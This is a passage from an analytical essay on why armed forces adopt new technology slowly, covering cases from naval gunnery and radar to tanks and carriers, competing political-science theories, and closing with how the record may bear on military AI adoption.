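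The carriers had similar problems. Jones describes fighter direction in these battles as unreliable, with ships operating singly or in loose pairs and no standard way of working together. At Santa Cruz, in October, Japanese aircraft got through, sank the carrier Hornet and damaged Enterprise.

In late November 1942 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered ships to set up what became the *combat information centre*. This was a room where a team plotted every report from radar, lookouts and radio, worked out what it meant and told the captain. It did for one ship what the filter room did for Fighter Command. Nimitz let each ship decide how to arrange it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Learning War* (2018), a review of a book by the historian Trent Hone, argues that this variation sped up innovation because officers could try different solutions to the same problem.

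Learning still took more than a year. Jones notes that the first formal bulletins on the battles of 1942 appeared in March 1943, and that the navy had no definitive guidance that spring on operating several carriers together. By early 1944 carrier groups had information centres, displays that showed radar contacts as a map, better radios and sets that identified friendly aircraft. Ship radar was usable by 1941 and widely fielded by late 1942, so integration came about three years after the technology was ready. Japan endangered American forces and possessions but not the survival of the United States. The delay occurred mainly because few commanders had trained with radar, and heavy losses at night did most to end it.

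## Is the reactionary general a myth?

American naval officers wanted radar in 1942 but still took more than a year to use it well. The popular explanation for military slowness instead blames generals and admirals who disliked new machines because the machines threatened their way of life. A few writers, some with grudges, did the most to spread this explanation between the 1920s and the 1960s.

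The first critics were J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, who thought the generals had fought the First World War ineptly. They believed machines could make war short and rational again if soldiers "had the wit to use them", as the historian Brian Holden Reid puts it. Liddell Hart wrote for national newspapers from 1924, so he reached far more people than the officers he criticised did. In a 1999 review of two books on Liddell Hart in the London Review of Books, Geoffrey Best repeats Holden Reid's point that officers might have listened more carefully if the two men had been less scornful of professional soldiers' intelligence.

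Alan Clark gave the picture of the reactionary general its best-known title in *The Donkeys* (1961), a history of the British attacks of 1915. The title comes from a conversation in which one German general tells another that the English soldiers are lions led by donkeys. Clark credited the conversation to a German memoir, but nobody has found it there. The book also stops in 1915, so it leaves out the years in which the army learned to attack.

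Edward Katzenbach, an American historian, turned the complaint into a general argument in a 1958 article on horse cavalry in the twentieth century. According to Searle's article in Nuova Antologia Militare, Katzenbach argued that military reform slows down in peacetime and that officers defended the horse out of concern for prestige. A 1971 collection co-edited by Kenneth Waltz reprinted the article and brought it to students of international politics. Katzenbach did not treat all cavalry alike. The U.S. Army's *From Horses to Tanks* quotes his remark that American cavalrymen were really mounted infantry, who rode into action and then fought on foot.

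### Morison and the rolling ship

The most careful of these studies is Morison (1950), an essay by the American historian Elting Morison on how his country's navy learned to shoot. Before 1898 a gunner set his gun for the estimated range, waited for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target, and fired. He had to press the button slightly early to allow for his own reaction time. If a ship rolls five degrees in ten seconds, a gunner who misjudges that interval by a third of a second is out by a sixth of a degree:

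- 1,600 yards × tan(0.167°) ≈ 4.7 yards, or 14 feet

That is enough to miss a target 25 feet high. In 1899 five American ships each fired at an old lightship from 1,600 yards for five minutes. They hit it twice in total, both times in the sails.

The British captain Percy Scott noticed that his best gunner turned the elevating wheel back and forth to follow the target. Scott changed the gears so that every gunner could do this, and mounted the telescope so that it did not recoil into the gunner's eye. William Sims, then a junior American officer in China, learned the method from him in 1900 and sent Washington thirteen reports on it over two years. The Navy's bureaus at first ignored the reports, then replied that American equipment was as good as British and that an experiment had proved the method impossible, because five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough. The experimenters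 had tested the gun on dry land, where the men had to start and stop its whole weight. At sea a gun tends to keep pointing the same way while the ship rolls beneath it, so the gunner has much less to do. Officials then called Sims an egotist and a liar. He wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in late 1902 to take charge of target practice. A few years later one gunner hit a target fifteen times in a minute at 1,600 yards.

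Morison described the navy as a society built around its weapons. He thought officials resisted because they sensed, correctly, that a new way of shooting would change their ranks and routines, not because they were stupid. Gunnery officers did become more powerful after 1903. He also blamed Sims, who wanted "scalps" and made it hard for his opponents to give way with dignity. Morison had a family interest, having married Sims's daughter, but the dry-land experiment is good evidence that officials were defending their own designs.

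His evidence is weaker on how long such resistance lasts. Sims got the navy to change in about two years, in peacetime. It had just beaten Spain with the old method, although only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit. Most of the armies that faced dangerous enemies took longer to change.

### What Liddell Hart did to his own record

*Liddell Hart and the Weight of History* (1988), by the American political scientist John Mearsheimer, accuses Liddell Hart of inventing much of the story that British and French generals ignored his ideas on armoured warfare, the Germans took them up, and France fell as a result. *Change of Hart* (1989), a review by the historian Michael Howard, sets out the charge. Liddell Hart had written about fast armoured attacks in the 1920s, but by 1939 he was arguing that the anti-tank gun had made them hopeless and that Britain should not send an army to France. Neville Chamberlain's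 government listened to him and used his views to justify its policy of limited liability.

After the war Liddell Hart questioned captured German generals and pressed them to say that they owed their methods to him. He then quoted their statements as proof, often after helping them publish their memoirs in English. In the most famous case, Guderian acknowledged a debt to Liddell Hart in his memoirs. A reader's letter to the London Review of Books cites Guderian's biographer Kenneth Macksey, who found that the acknowledgement appeared only in the English edition and thought Guderian had added it to flatter Liddell Hart.

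Howard had been Liddell Hart's friend and had reviewed his memoirs, by his own account, "far too kindly", but he accepted most of this. He disagreed with Mearsheimer about why Liddell Hart had changed his mind. Mearsheimer thought it was because the army had rejected him, while Howard thought Liddell Hart had realised that his methods would fail against a prepared defence and, like many of his generation, dreaded another war.

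Given Mearsheimer's case, historians cannot treat Liddell Hart as a reliable witness against the generals. The generals are still open to criticism, because the evidence for the British decisions of 1935 and the French doctrine of 1921 does not depend on him. But historians can no longer assume that a clear and correct alternative was available and that only prejudice kept soldiers from seeing it.

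### "That day has not yet arrived"

The simplest defence of armies that were slow to adopt a weapon is that it was not good enough when they declined it. A chapter in *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) describes the tank of 1918 as a weapon "of potential and promise rather than performance", and argues that hasty judgements after 1945 distorted the history of armoured warfare. It was reasonable to doubt Fuller's untried plan to paralyse the German army in 1919 by sending tanks against its headquarters, because most of the tanks at Amiens had broken down within days.

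Even experts on the tank misjudged its future. Hugh Elles, who had commanded the Tank Corps in France, told the 1926 cavalry committee that cross-country armoured cars would replace it.

However, an officer can keep saying "not yet" indefinitely. A British general wrote in 1920 that the horse would one day become obsolete, but not yet, and another told a committee in 1926 that the day "has not yet arrived". The committee agreed, and kept the cavalry division's guns horse-drawn until armoured cars began to replace horsemen. An officer who means "not yet" as a technical judgement should be able to name the test result that would change his mind, and should want the test run.

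### Money and missions

David French's case that the British cavalry lacked funds is part of a wider argument that budgets and tasks set the pace of change. Some of the best evidence for it comes from Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, whom Searle accuses of protecting the cavalry. In 1921 he wrote that tanks and tracked vehicles would be useful in India, where a war with Afghanistan would need more camels and mules than the army could find. Philip Chetwode, a cavalry general, wrote in the same month that the cavalry "must look forward or they will cease to exist". Five years later the committee could propose extra spending only if it found an equal saving elsewhere. Field Marshal William Birdwood told it that the empire might need horsemen against Soviet Russia in Afghanistan or Persia, a sensible concern for an army that expected to fight there.

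Waiting can also be a good strategy. Matthew Tattar, of the U.S. Naval War College, argues that armed forces copy and counter new weapons so quickly in war that being first brings little lasting advantage, according to The Signal (2025). Ukraine and Russia, for example, both have drones. This partly excuses armies that let others experiment, but only if they can survive long enough to copy. Britain had four years to catch up after 1914, but France had only six weeks in 1940.

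Money cannot explain the General Staff's refusal of extra machine guns before 1914.

### The inventions that armies were right to refuse

Historians write about the good weapons that armies turned away and seldom about the bad ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that inventors offer a war ministry 200 weapons, of which ten are worth having, and that its officials judge nine out of ten correctly:

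- they buy 9 of the 10 good weapons and 19 of the 190 bad ones
- they refuse 171 bad weapons and 1 good one

Even if officials were good judges, two-thirds of the weapons they bought would fail. They would be right in 171 of their 172 refusals, but they would be known for the one they got wrong. The Air Ministry's decision in 1935 to drop the radio beam for disabling aircraft is not remembered as a failure of imagination.

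People also underrate how long old equipment remains useful. In an essay for the U.S. Army War College, the strategist Christopher Tuck (2023) draws on the historian David Edgerton's work on this bias. The German army used more horses in the Second World War than the British army did in the First. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, claimed that nobody used tanks any more, but within a few years Ukrainian soldiers were fighting with tanks and even an old Maxim gun.

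The argument from forgotten failures explains well why a typical refusal might be sensible. It explains the famous refusals less well, because by the time armed forces faced those decisions, the odds of success were far better than one in twenty. Sims could point to ships that were already shooting well, and the Admiralty had months of results from its own Dutch convoys.

### The cavalry's defenders

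Stephen Badsey and Gervase Phillips argue that the cavalry, the stock example of military backwardness, adapted well. Phillips (2011) found European cavalry capable of serious reform before 1914, and Badsey (2008) judges the British cavalry's performance on the Western Front favourably. Historians who share this view also cite Palestine in 1917–18 and the Soviet–Polish War of 1919–20, where cavalry still had room to move. In Phillips's view, the fact that interwar armies kept cavalry does not prove that their officers disliked technology.

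By contrast, Andrew Winrow's 2014 thesis on the British mounted infantry found that they had done well in colonial wars. The army still abolished them in 1913, and Winrow thought the cavalry's arguments against them were shallow.

The cavalry's use of its own successes is more damaging. At Beersheba in October 1917, Australian horsemen charged and captured Ottoman positions. According to HistoryNet, the defenders had no barbed wire and only shallow trenches, and many had set their sights for long range, so their bullets passed overhead. British military journals acknowledged these conditions at the time, but the 1926 committee still cited Palestine as proof that the sword or lance remained essential.

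I find Badsey and Phillips convincing up to 1918 but much less so afterwards. American cavalry leaders were also slow to adapt. *Adaptation to Change*, a study of the American cavalry's mechanisation, found that the army sent reconnaissance units to Europe with the wrong mission, organisation and equipment as a result.

### When innovation does harm

Most of the revisionists defend delay. Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist, goes further and disputes the assumption that an army fights better because it has changed more. Kuo's article *Dangerous Changes* (*International Security*, 2022) argues that innovation can weaken an armed force, and is most likely to when the state has more commitments than it can pay for. A service in that position hopes that one new method will let it do everything. It cannot afford both old and new methods, so it runs down its existing strengths before it has clear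 evidence that the new method works. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, argues that in war the new method cannot do the job alone, the enemy exploits the gaps left by lost skills, and units have to relearn older ways of fighting.

Kuo's main example is British armour. In Tuck's summary, Kuo argues that the interwar army's doctrine was radical, whereas critics usually accuse the army of changing too little. On this account, the army embraced mechanisation, set up an experimental force and planned for a war of manoeuvre, but relied too much on tanks and too little on combined arms.

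The fighting in North Africa supports the charge. A British armoured division of 1941 had two brigades made up almost wholly of tanks, and a small separate group of infantry and guns. Most of the tanks carried a two-pounder gun that fired solid shot but no explosive shell, so a crew could do little against a hidden anti-tank gun except hit it directly or fire a machine gun. The tank brigades had little infantry or artillery to deal with such guns, and little practice working with either.

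In Operation Battleaxe in June 1941, the British lost about ninety of their roughly 200 tanks in three days, many of them to German anti-tank guns. The Germans permanently lost about a dozen. In November the 22nd Armoured Brigade charged Italian positions at Bir el Gubi with hardly any infantry or artillery, and lost around forty or more tanks. German commanders learned to draw British tanks onto their anti-tank guns before sending their own tanks forward. In 1942 the British army replaced one of the two tank brigades in each armoured division with an infantry brigade.

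If Kuo is right, some of the supposed reactionaries were right too. On his account, the officers who told Fuller and George Lindsay that tanks needed infantry and guns were defending cooperation between the arms, the skill the army later lacked most.

His evidence for the harm is better than his evidence for its cause. The interwar army kept few tanks and spent heavily on trucks for everyone else, so it did not sacrifice its infantry and artillery to pay for tanks. It lost its skill at combining arms because of budget cuts and a lack of large exercises. StrategyPage's *Book Review*, on a history of the army from 1918 to 1940, says that cooperation between aircraft and ground troops did not return to its 1918 standard until 1942–43. It also counts the 7th Armoured Division as an interwar success. That division had a similar tank-heavy organisation when it helped to destroy a far larger Italian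 army in the winter of 1940–41, so the faults did serious harm only against a better opponent.

Kuo's other cases include the "pentomic" division, which the American army designed in the 1950s for nuclear battlefields and soon abandoned. *Imitating US Doctrine Cost Europe Its Heavy Combat Power* examines a more recent parallel, estimating how many tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and heavy guns Britain, Germany and Canada lost between 1990 and 2022 by following American doctrine for distant expeditions. Budgets fell over the same period, so doctrine can account for only part of the loss.

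### Revising the revisionists

The best-known reply is Azar Gat's *British Armour Theory and the Rise of the Panzer Arm* (2000), which drew on German sources that earlier historians had not used. According to its publisher, the book clears Liddell Hart of some of the serious charges against him and shows that British theory and practice decisively influenced the founders of the panzer force.

German documents from the time are much better evidence than anything the generals told Liddell Hart after 1945. If Gat is right, the British reformers' ideas were good enough for Britain's most dangerous enemy to adopt, which makes the British army's reluctance harder to excuse. But his argument is compatible with Kuo's. German officers could have learned from British exercises that armour should fight in large mobile formations directed by radio, and still rejected Fuller's belief that it needed little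 support from other arms. The mixed make-up of the panzer divisions suggests that they did reject it.

### Where the excuses run out

| Case | Fair excuse | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Union rifles, 1861–65 | Emergency, too few factories | Ripley's failure to seek a regimental trial |
| American naval gunnery, 1900–02 | Surprising claims from a junior officer | A test on dry land |
| British machine guns, 1909–14 | Rivals had no more | Refusal of extra guns when money was on offer |
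| Convoys, early 1917 | Few destroyers, misleading statistics | No trial on an Atlantic route before April |
| British armour, 1935–39 | Money went to the air force | A suppressed tank manual |
| French armour, 1935–40 | Short service, success in 1918 | Control over what officers could publish; no change of tactics after Poland |

In most of these cases, officers passed up an inexpensive trial that could have shown whether they were wrong. This fault is narrower than hatred of machines but more serious, because an army can have good reasons to delay a purchase but gains little by avoiding a trial. The Red Army does not belong in the table, because Stalin had killed many of its boldest innovators.

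Reactionary officers existed, but their dislike of machines rarely explains why a whole army was slow to adopt new technology.

### Prudent delay is still delay

People who expect armed forces to adopt AI slowly sometimes cite the conservatism of generals, but the revisionists have weakened that argument. If unready weapons and tight budgets caused most of the past delays, a reliable, well-funded weapon might spread quickly.

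The revision still does not support the strong form of the claim about rivalry, because the armies delayed even if they had good reasons. If the Union in 1861 and the British Army in 1915 were already moving about as fast as their factories allowed, generals more afraid of the danger could not have sped them up much.

Present-day officers may also be too optimistic about new technology. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* argues that American forces tend to expect too much of new equipment because of a "can-do" culture, competition between the services, and programme managers who overstate their case to win funds. Kuo, in *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (George Mason University, 2025), calls his subject particularly important now that armed forces are deciding how to respond to emerging technologies.

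Kuo's theory suggests that a threatened armed force may adopt something new quickly and fight worse for it, an outcome that neither the strong nor the weak form of the claim describes. Kuo expects bad gambles when a force's commitments grow, and a dangerous rival adds to them. The twenty-nine mechanised corps that Stalin ordered in 1940–41 may be an example, since the Soviet army was by then in a great hurry.

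## What decides how fast an armed force adopts?

If fear of an enemy determined how fast armed forces adopt technology, the most endangered forces would have the shortest lags. In the table, the lag is the number of years between a technology becoming usable and the force having integrated it.

| Case | Usable | Threat | Fielded | Integrated (lag) | Main causes of delay | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
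| Union breech-loading rifles | 1861 | Existential | 1861–65, mostly to cavalry | Not during the war; infantry standard in 1866 (5 years) | Emergency, few factories, no regimental trial | Success in use, more factories |
| British machine guns | About 1890 | Indirect until 1914 | About 1889 | 1916–17 (about 26 years) | Satisfaction with matching rivals' numbers | Casualties of 1914–15 |
| British trench-attack methods | 1916 | Serious | 1916 | 1917–18 (1–2 years) | Too few shells, half-trained army | Combat, factories, schools |
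| British convoys | July 1916 | Existential from February 1917 | May–August 1917 | Mid-1918 (2 years) | Few destroyers, misleading statistics | Sinkings of April 1917, coal-ship trial |
| British tank formations | About 1933 | Distant, then serious from 1934 | Few by 1939 | 1942 at the earliest (9 years) | Money, then priority for the air force and rivalry between branches | New policy in 1939, defeats in the desert |
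| French tank formations | About 1933 | Existential | 1935–40 | Not by the defeat of 1940 | Doctrine of 1918, short service | Nothing before defeat |
| German tank formations | About 1933 | Low in the late 1930s, high from September 1939 | From 1935 | Mostly by May 1940 (7 years) | Treaty, production, disagreement | Money, experience of Poland |
| Soviet tank formations | About 1933 | Feared throughout, immediate from mid-1940 | 1932 | Late 1942 (9 years) | Purge, few radios, hasty expansion | Defeats of 1941–42 |
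| British carriers | Mid-1930s | Distant | From 1918 | About 1944 (9 years) | Divided control, money, old ships | War, American supplies |
| American carriers | Mid-1930s | Serious, but not to survival | From the 1920s | 1942–44 (7–9 years) | Faith in the battleship | Pearl Harbor |
| British radar and fighter control | 1937 | Existential | 1937–39 | 1940 by day (3 years) | Time to build | Fear of bombing kept it short |
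| American ship radar | 1941 | Serious, but not to survival | 1942 | Early 1944 (3 years) | Few trained commanders | Losses at night |

The integration dates are judgements, and most could reasonably be a year or two earlier or later. Tank formations able to fight independently became usable sometime between 1931 and about 1935, so all four tank rows use 1933 to keep them comparable.

National survival was at stake in five of the table's rows. Britain integrated convoys and radar within two or three years, while the Union, France and the Soviet Union moved far more slowly. The United States could not be conquered, yet its navy learned to use ship radar about as quickly as Britain learned to use fighter control. Something besides the threat must account for the difference in speed, and political scientists have four main explanations.

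### Frightened ministers

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen tested two theories against the history of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. Organisation theory holds that large organisations protect their routines, budgets and independence, so an armed force left alone tends to stagnate. Balance-of-power theory holds that states respond to danger from abroad. Posen found the second more useful. As a threat grows, civilian leaders examine their forces more closely and impose changes, often with the help of unconventional officers, whom he calls mavericks.

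If balance-of-power theory is right, all three countries should have stagnated in the 1920s and changed quickly once Germany rearmed. British air defence fits this pattern. The British army fits less well, because ministers intervened there too but told it to prepare for less. A balance-of-power theorist can reply that relying on France was also a response to danger, and a cheap one. That is reasonable, but it means that a threat makes a government respond, though not necessarily by adopting the new weapon.

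France is harder for Posen's theory to explain. Its war ministers had good reason to fear Germany, yet they defended the generals' doctrine. The German army changed too early to fit the theory, since Seeckt's committees were rethinking war when no minister was pressing them to. Posen did not study the Soviet Union, where the civilian leader intervened more than anywhere else and did enormous harm.

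The theory fits wartime cases better. Simon Cameron ordered repeating rifles against Ripley's advice, and Lloyd George pressed for machine guns and convoys. But the first of those rifles took a year to arrive, so a minister's order was not enough without a factory able to fill it.

### Careers for specialists

Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1994, first published in 1991) argues that armed forces can respond to a changing strategic situation, and that change comes from within the services. In his account, peacetime change begins when respected senior officers develop a new idea of how to win the next war. They then create promotion paths so that young officers who practise the new skill can reach high command.

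Haelig writes in *Contemporary American Military Innovation* that Rosen saw little direct role for civilians in military innovation, and thought senior officers acted more on their general view of the world than on intelligence about a particular enemy. The process is slow because young officers have to rise through the ranks. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) describes change in a service as moving at a generational pace.

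American carriers fit this well. About twenty years passed between the founding of Moffett's Bureau of Aeronautics and Pearl Harbor, long enough for a lieutenant to become a captain. But the requirement that carrier captains be qualified fliers came from Congress, so outsiders helped build even this career path.

Rosen's theory also fits much of the European record. Britain's Fleet Air Arm offered poor careers and adopted new technology poorly. In Germany, Beck and Fritsch gave tank officers divisions to command. In France, Weygand backed the cavalry's mechanised division, but Doumenc reportedly learned that his promotion depended on giving up his ideas. In the Soviet Union, Tukhachevsky was the kind of senior patron Rosen had in mind, until Stalin had him executed.

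The theory is weaker at predicting which senior officers will want change. Milne set up Britain's experimental force, and his successor, Montgomery-Massingberd, led the army when it suppressed its tank manual. Both rose through the same service, so its promotion system cannot explain the difference between them.

Rosen expected adoption to work differently in war, when officers can test a method in combat and casualties open posts for people who are used to it. But commanders also need a good measure of success, and they cannot choose one unless they know what the method is supposed to achieve. For too long, the Admiralty judged its patrols by how busy they were instead of by how many ships arrived.

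Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) revisits Rosen's claim that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime and that war favours smaller adaptations. The British army of 1916–18 is a strong counterexample. In about two years, it changed how its infantry and artillery fought, while losing hundreds of thousands of men.

### Who built Britain's air defence?

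Posen and Rosen disagree most directly about Fighter Command. Posen argues that the government imposed a defensive strategy on an air force devoted to bombing, in 1934 began the work that led to radar, and in 1937 gave fighters priority. He treats Dowding as the maverick in this case. Rosen argues that air defence developed steadily from 1923 with the support of the RAF's own leaders. The historian John Ferris thinks this preparation made the Battle of Britain an easy British victory.

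Alexander's *'Despised and Neglected'?* gives good evidence for the airmen. In 1923 an RAF officer and an army officer planned a belt of sky fifteen miles deep, running past London from Cambridgeshire to Wiltshire, in which searchlights would pick out night raiders for the fighters. They calculated how much warning the fighters needed to climb to the bombers' height and placed the belt accordingly.

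That July Sir Hugh Trenchard, the head of the RAF, proposed 39 squadrons of bombers and 13 of fighters. Four senior officers each suggested a different split:

- fighter squadrons proposed: 14, 16, 19 and 20
- average: 69 ÷ 4 = 17.25

Trenchard settled on 17 fighter squadrons. He believed in bombing as firmly as his critics say, but he let his subordinates influence him. In the exercises of 1931, the defenders intercepted 83 per cent of daylight raids on London and 46 per cent of night raids. Interception is easier in an exercise than in a war, because the defenders know that raids are coming, but these results are hard to reconcile with Posen's view that almost nothing useful existed before 1934.

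Jordan, in *The Air Defence of Great Britain*, reaches a similar conclusion and rejects the story that mavericks and far-sighted civilians overcame an air staff obsessed with bombers. Both articles appeared in the RAF's own journal, and Alexander was a serving officer, so both writers had some reason to favour the airmen. But Alexander cites minutes and exercise reports written at the time.

The airmen's case is much weaker on money. At each turning point, ministers reacted to a threat:

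- In June 1917 German bombers killed 162 people in a daylight raid on London. Within weeks the War Cabinet put all the city's air defences under one commander.
- In January 1920, with no enemy in sight, the RAF disbanded its last home fighter squadron, and for three months it had none.
- In 1922 and 1923 governments alarmed by the French air force ordered a home force of 23 squadrons and then 52, despite the Ten Year Rule.
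- In 1934 senior officials from the Foreign Office and the Treasury asked for 25 more squadrons. The chiefs of staff resisted, and Sir Edward Ellington, then head of the RAF, refused any more fighters until the 52 squadrons were complete. Chamberlain overruled them.

Inskip's 1937 decision to put fighters first met the same resistance. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* quotes an airman saying that belief in the offensive had "possessed religious force" in the RAF.

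The scientists' role in air defence does not settle the dispute in Posen's favour either. Tizard visited the air defence headquarters in October 1934, before his committee existed, and the committee met there five days before the Daventry test. Cortes, who studied the scientists' role, notes that they could only make recommendations, which RAF officers could reject.

Ministers decided how much air defence Britain would have, but I think the money of 1934–37 took effect so quickly because airmen decided how it would work. The service already had operations rooms, observers and officers who had practised interception for a decade. When ministers doubled the army's budget in 1939, the army had no comparable armoured organisation to spend it on.

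### Culture, money and organisation

Elizabeth Kier argues that an army's culture shapes how its officers understand a threat, as when French generals concluded that short-service conscripts could only defend. Her theory also fits the German, British and Soviet cases, but only because it is easy to choose the relevant part of a culture once the result is known. It would predict that German officers, who already valued manoeuvre and initiative, would easily accept panzer divisions, that the British army would rather convert old cavalry regiments than disband them, and that Soviet officers who had fought a civil war of movement would like deep battle. Culture also changes slowly, so it does not readily explain why the Red Army created, abolished and recreated its mechanised corps within nine years.

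Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a state needs two things to adopt a military innovation: the money to buy or build it, and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it. He calls the two together *adoption capacity*.

Carriers require a great deal of both money and reorganisation. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, carriers spread further after 1945 than the ability to fight with them. Most naval powers gave up competing, relied on an alliance with the United States, or looked for ways to sink carriers with submarines and missiles. Al Jundi's review of the same book adds that the Soviet navy had the money but still could not build a comparable carrier. Nuclear weapons were also very expensive but required less reorganisation, so money was the main barrier.

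Of the four theories, Horowitz's theory best explains why forces field a weapon long before they integrate it. The Soviet Union had factories but too few trained men, so it fielded tanks early but used them well only later. France found it easier to pay for tanks than to trust junior officers to improvise with them. Britain invented the carrier but then divided control of its aircraft between two ministries. Germany built its panzer divisions in an army that was expanding from 100,000 men and had fewer established units to convert. Horowitz found that the dreadnought, a new type of battleship that appeared in 1906, gave newer naval powers such as Germany a similar advantage by making older fleets obsolete.

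The theory that adoption depends on capacity fails where adoption was cheap and simple. The extra machine guns that the School of Musketry wanted in 1909 would have cost little, and the first convoys needed no new ships. Both services could have made the change and chose not to. The theory can also become circular, because the easiest evidence to find that an organisation lacked the capacity to adopt something is that it did not adopt it.

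Horowitz also weakens the strong form of the claim about rivalry. A threatened state can adopt a rival's weapon, but it can also find a way to defeat that weapon or rely on an ally for protection. Britain's army policy in the 1930s relied on France, and it failed only when France was defeated in 1940.

### Change that begins in the units

These theories mostly place the decision near the top, with ministers, senior officers or governments. Haelig calls Rosen's theory bottom-up, but in it senior officers start the process. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, credits Adam Grissom with drawing attention to this bias in a 2006 review of the field. Grissom sorted the research into four schools, which explained change by relations between civilians and officers, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, or culture. All four emphasised change from the top down and explained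 much less about change that began with troops in the field.

Engineers designed the German 88-millimetre gun to shoot down aircraft, but German crews in the Spanish Civil War used it against tanks. An army review in 1937 dismissed it for that purpose. Troops kept using it against tanks, and in 1940 and 1941 it stopped British tanks that ordinary German anti-tank guns could not.

People well below the air staff also contributed to British air defence. Warrant Officer R. M. Woodley had run the fighter force's operations room since at least 1931, and in 1937 he and a scientist, E. J. C. Dixon, worked out procedures for handling radar reports. Alexander credits the station commander at Biggin Hill with the method of judging an interception course by eye.

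Research on such changes has grown quickly since 2006. An article in Small Wars Journal lists seven schools of thought, including a bottom-up school, where Grissom had four. Some of the research is sceptical. Griffin cites Sergio Catignani, who studied the British army in Afghanistan and argued that units which adapt well on their own may reduce the pressure on the whole army to learn. Nina Kollars found that soldiers who built their own armed trucks solved the immediate problem without permanently changing the army.

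In these cases, units often found solutions first and headquarters then made them general practice. British platoons worked out how to use the Lewis gun, but their methods were widely adopted only after headquarters issued the training manual SS 143 and set up schools. Nimitz's order on combat information centres combined experimentation by units with direction from headquarters.

### Peace, war and feedback

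Except for the Union's rifles, armed forces adopted a technology fastest when it became usable during a war or shortly before one. Trench-attack methods, convoys and radar took one to three years to adopt, while machine guns, tanks and carriers took seven to about 26.

The comparison exaggerates this difference. Integration means getting a technology's full effect, which only combat reliably shows, so peacetime forces will nearly always look late. Several of the wartime changes were also smaller than building an armoured division. Still, no force in the table fully integrated a technology before using it in a war. Fighter Command came closest, and it had inherited the methods used to defend London in 1917–18.

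Money and fear sped up the fielding of new equipment more reliably than its integration, because factories can work extra shifts but commanders still need years of practice. The Soviet Union fielded a mechanised corps ten years before it could use one well. France bought most of its modern tanks in about four years, and American ships had radar before their captains knew how to use it.

The clearest difference between the fast and slow cases is how soon officers could tell whether a method worked. In the convoy trial, they could see whether each ship arrived. Air defence exercises measured the percentage of raids intercepted, and American naval gunners, who changed their methods in two years of peace, could count hits on a target. By contrast, umpires had to guess what a tank brigade on Salisbury Plain would have done to a real enemy. The French army had no test of its own until Germany attacked,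 and the Red Army drew the wrong lesson from using a few hundred tanks in Spain.

Whether a force gets good feedback depends partly on luck, because hits are easier to count than the effects of an armoured breakthrough. But officers could also improve it, as the RAF did by rehearsing interceptions before it had a radar chain, and as Germany did by collecting reports from every unit after invading Poland. Even simple counts could be misleading, as the Admiralty's count of sailings was.

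### The trouble with famous cases

These patterns rest on only twelve cases, and the cases are not fully independent. Six are British and four concern tanks. Chamberlain influenced the fate of British tanks and radar at the same time, so those two cases partly reflect one decision. There are also too few cases to test the proposed explanations separately. Six yes-or-no factors, such as whether money was available or whether civilians intervened, can combine in 64 ways, so at least 52 combinations have no example in the table.

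Historians also chose these cases because they were dramatic. *All the Ships that Never Sank*, a 2020 conference paper, argues that severe selection bias undermines research on military innovation. Kuo (2021) notes that scholars have not systematically studied the risks of innovating. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists some new weapons that failed, including nuclear-powered bombers and the American navy's flying aircraft carriers of the 1930s. Including such failures in the research would make slow adoption look wiser.

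Adding quick, uneventful successes would have a different effect. In 1886 France introduced a rifle that used smokeless powder, and the other European great powers had done the same by the early 1890s. The new rifle fired further and did not hide the battlefield in smoke, yet soldiers could learn it in weeks and use it in their existing units. Few books cover this case, in which rivalry worked much as the strong form predicts.

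## Does the record carry over to artificial intelligence?

Smokeless-powder rifles suited the units that armies already had, while tanks and aircraft carriers forced armies and navies to reorganise. Some military uses of AI resemble the rifle, such as a program that helps a staff officer sort reports. Others, such as fleets of pilotless drones, resemble the tank. A single prediction of how fast armed forces will adopt AI will probably be wrong about one of these two kinds.

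### Who expects rivalry to speed military AI

The claim is official policy in the United States. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy in which its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He told officials to treat slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, meaning AI behaviour that does not fully match what people intend. Hegseth wanted his forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement Congress has not written into law, and he ordered a funding review of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

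The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* presents the rivalry with China as a contest to adopt AI rather than to invent it. China's government steers commercial technology into its armed forces through its policy of military-civil fusion. The article cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 AI-related contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded in 2023 and 2024. These contracts are good evidence that the armed forces are buying AI but weak evidence of how they use it, since a military can buy a technology without using it well, as France did with tanks before 1940.

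Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, argues that military AI is "abnormal" because the pressures that usually slow the adoption of new technology work badly in war. Companies hesitate to replace methods that work, and they lose money when their products fail. Commanders worry more that an enemy will find something better first, and much of the harm from failure falls on taxpayers, soldiers and civilians. Secrecy also hides mistakes that customers or courts would notice in civilian life. These are good reasons to expect governments to want speed and to meet little resistance, but they do not show that an army that wants to change will do it well.

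AI 2027, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in a race with China. The Pentagon takes a close interest when one of OpenBrain's models becomes nearly as good as the best human hackers and can run as thousands of copies. Chinese spies then steal the model, which heightens the sense of an arms race. In one passage the American government deploys AI "aggressively throughout the military and policymakers", partly because of the race with China. The scenario illustrates how rivalry could speed adoption but is not evidence that it will. In July 2025 the forecasters moved their median date for a key milestone, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, a year and a half later.

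### A historical argument and its premises

A sceptic can use the history of rifles, tanks and convoys to argue that rivalry will not force rapid adoption of AI:

1. Armed forces facing dangerous enemies adopted decisive technology late.
2. Their own organisation caused the delay.
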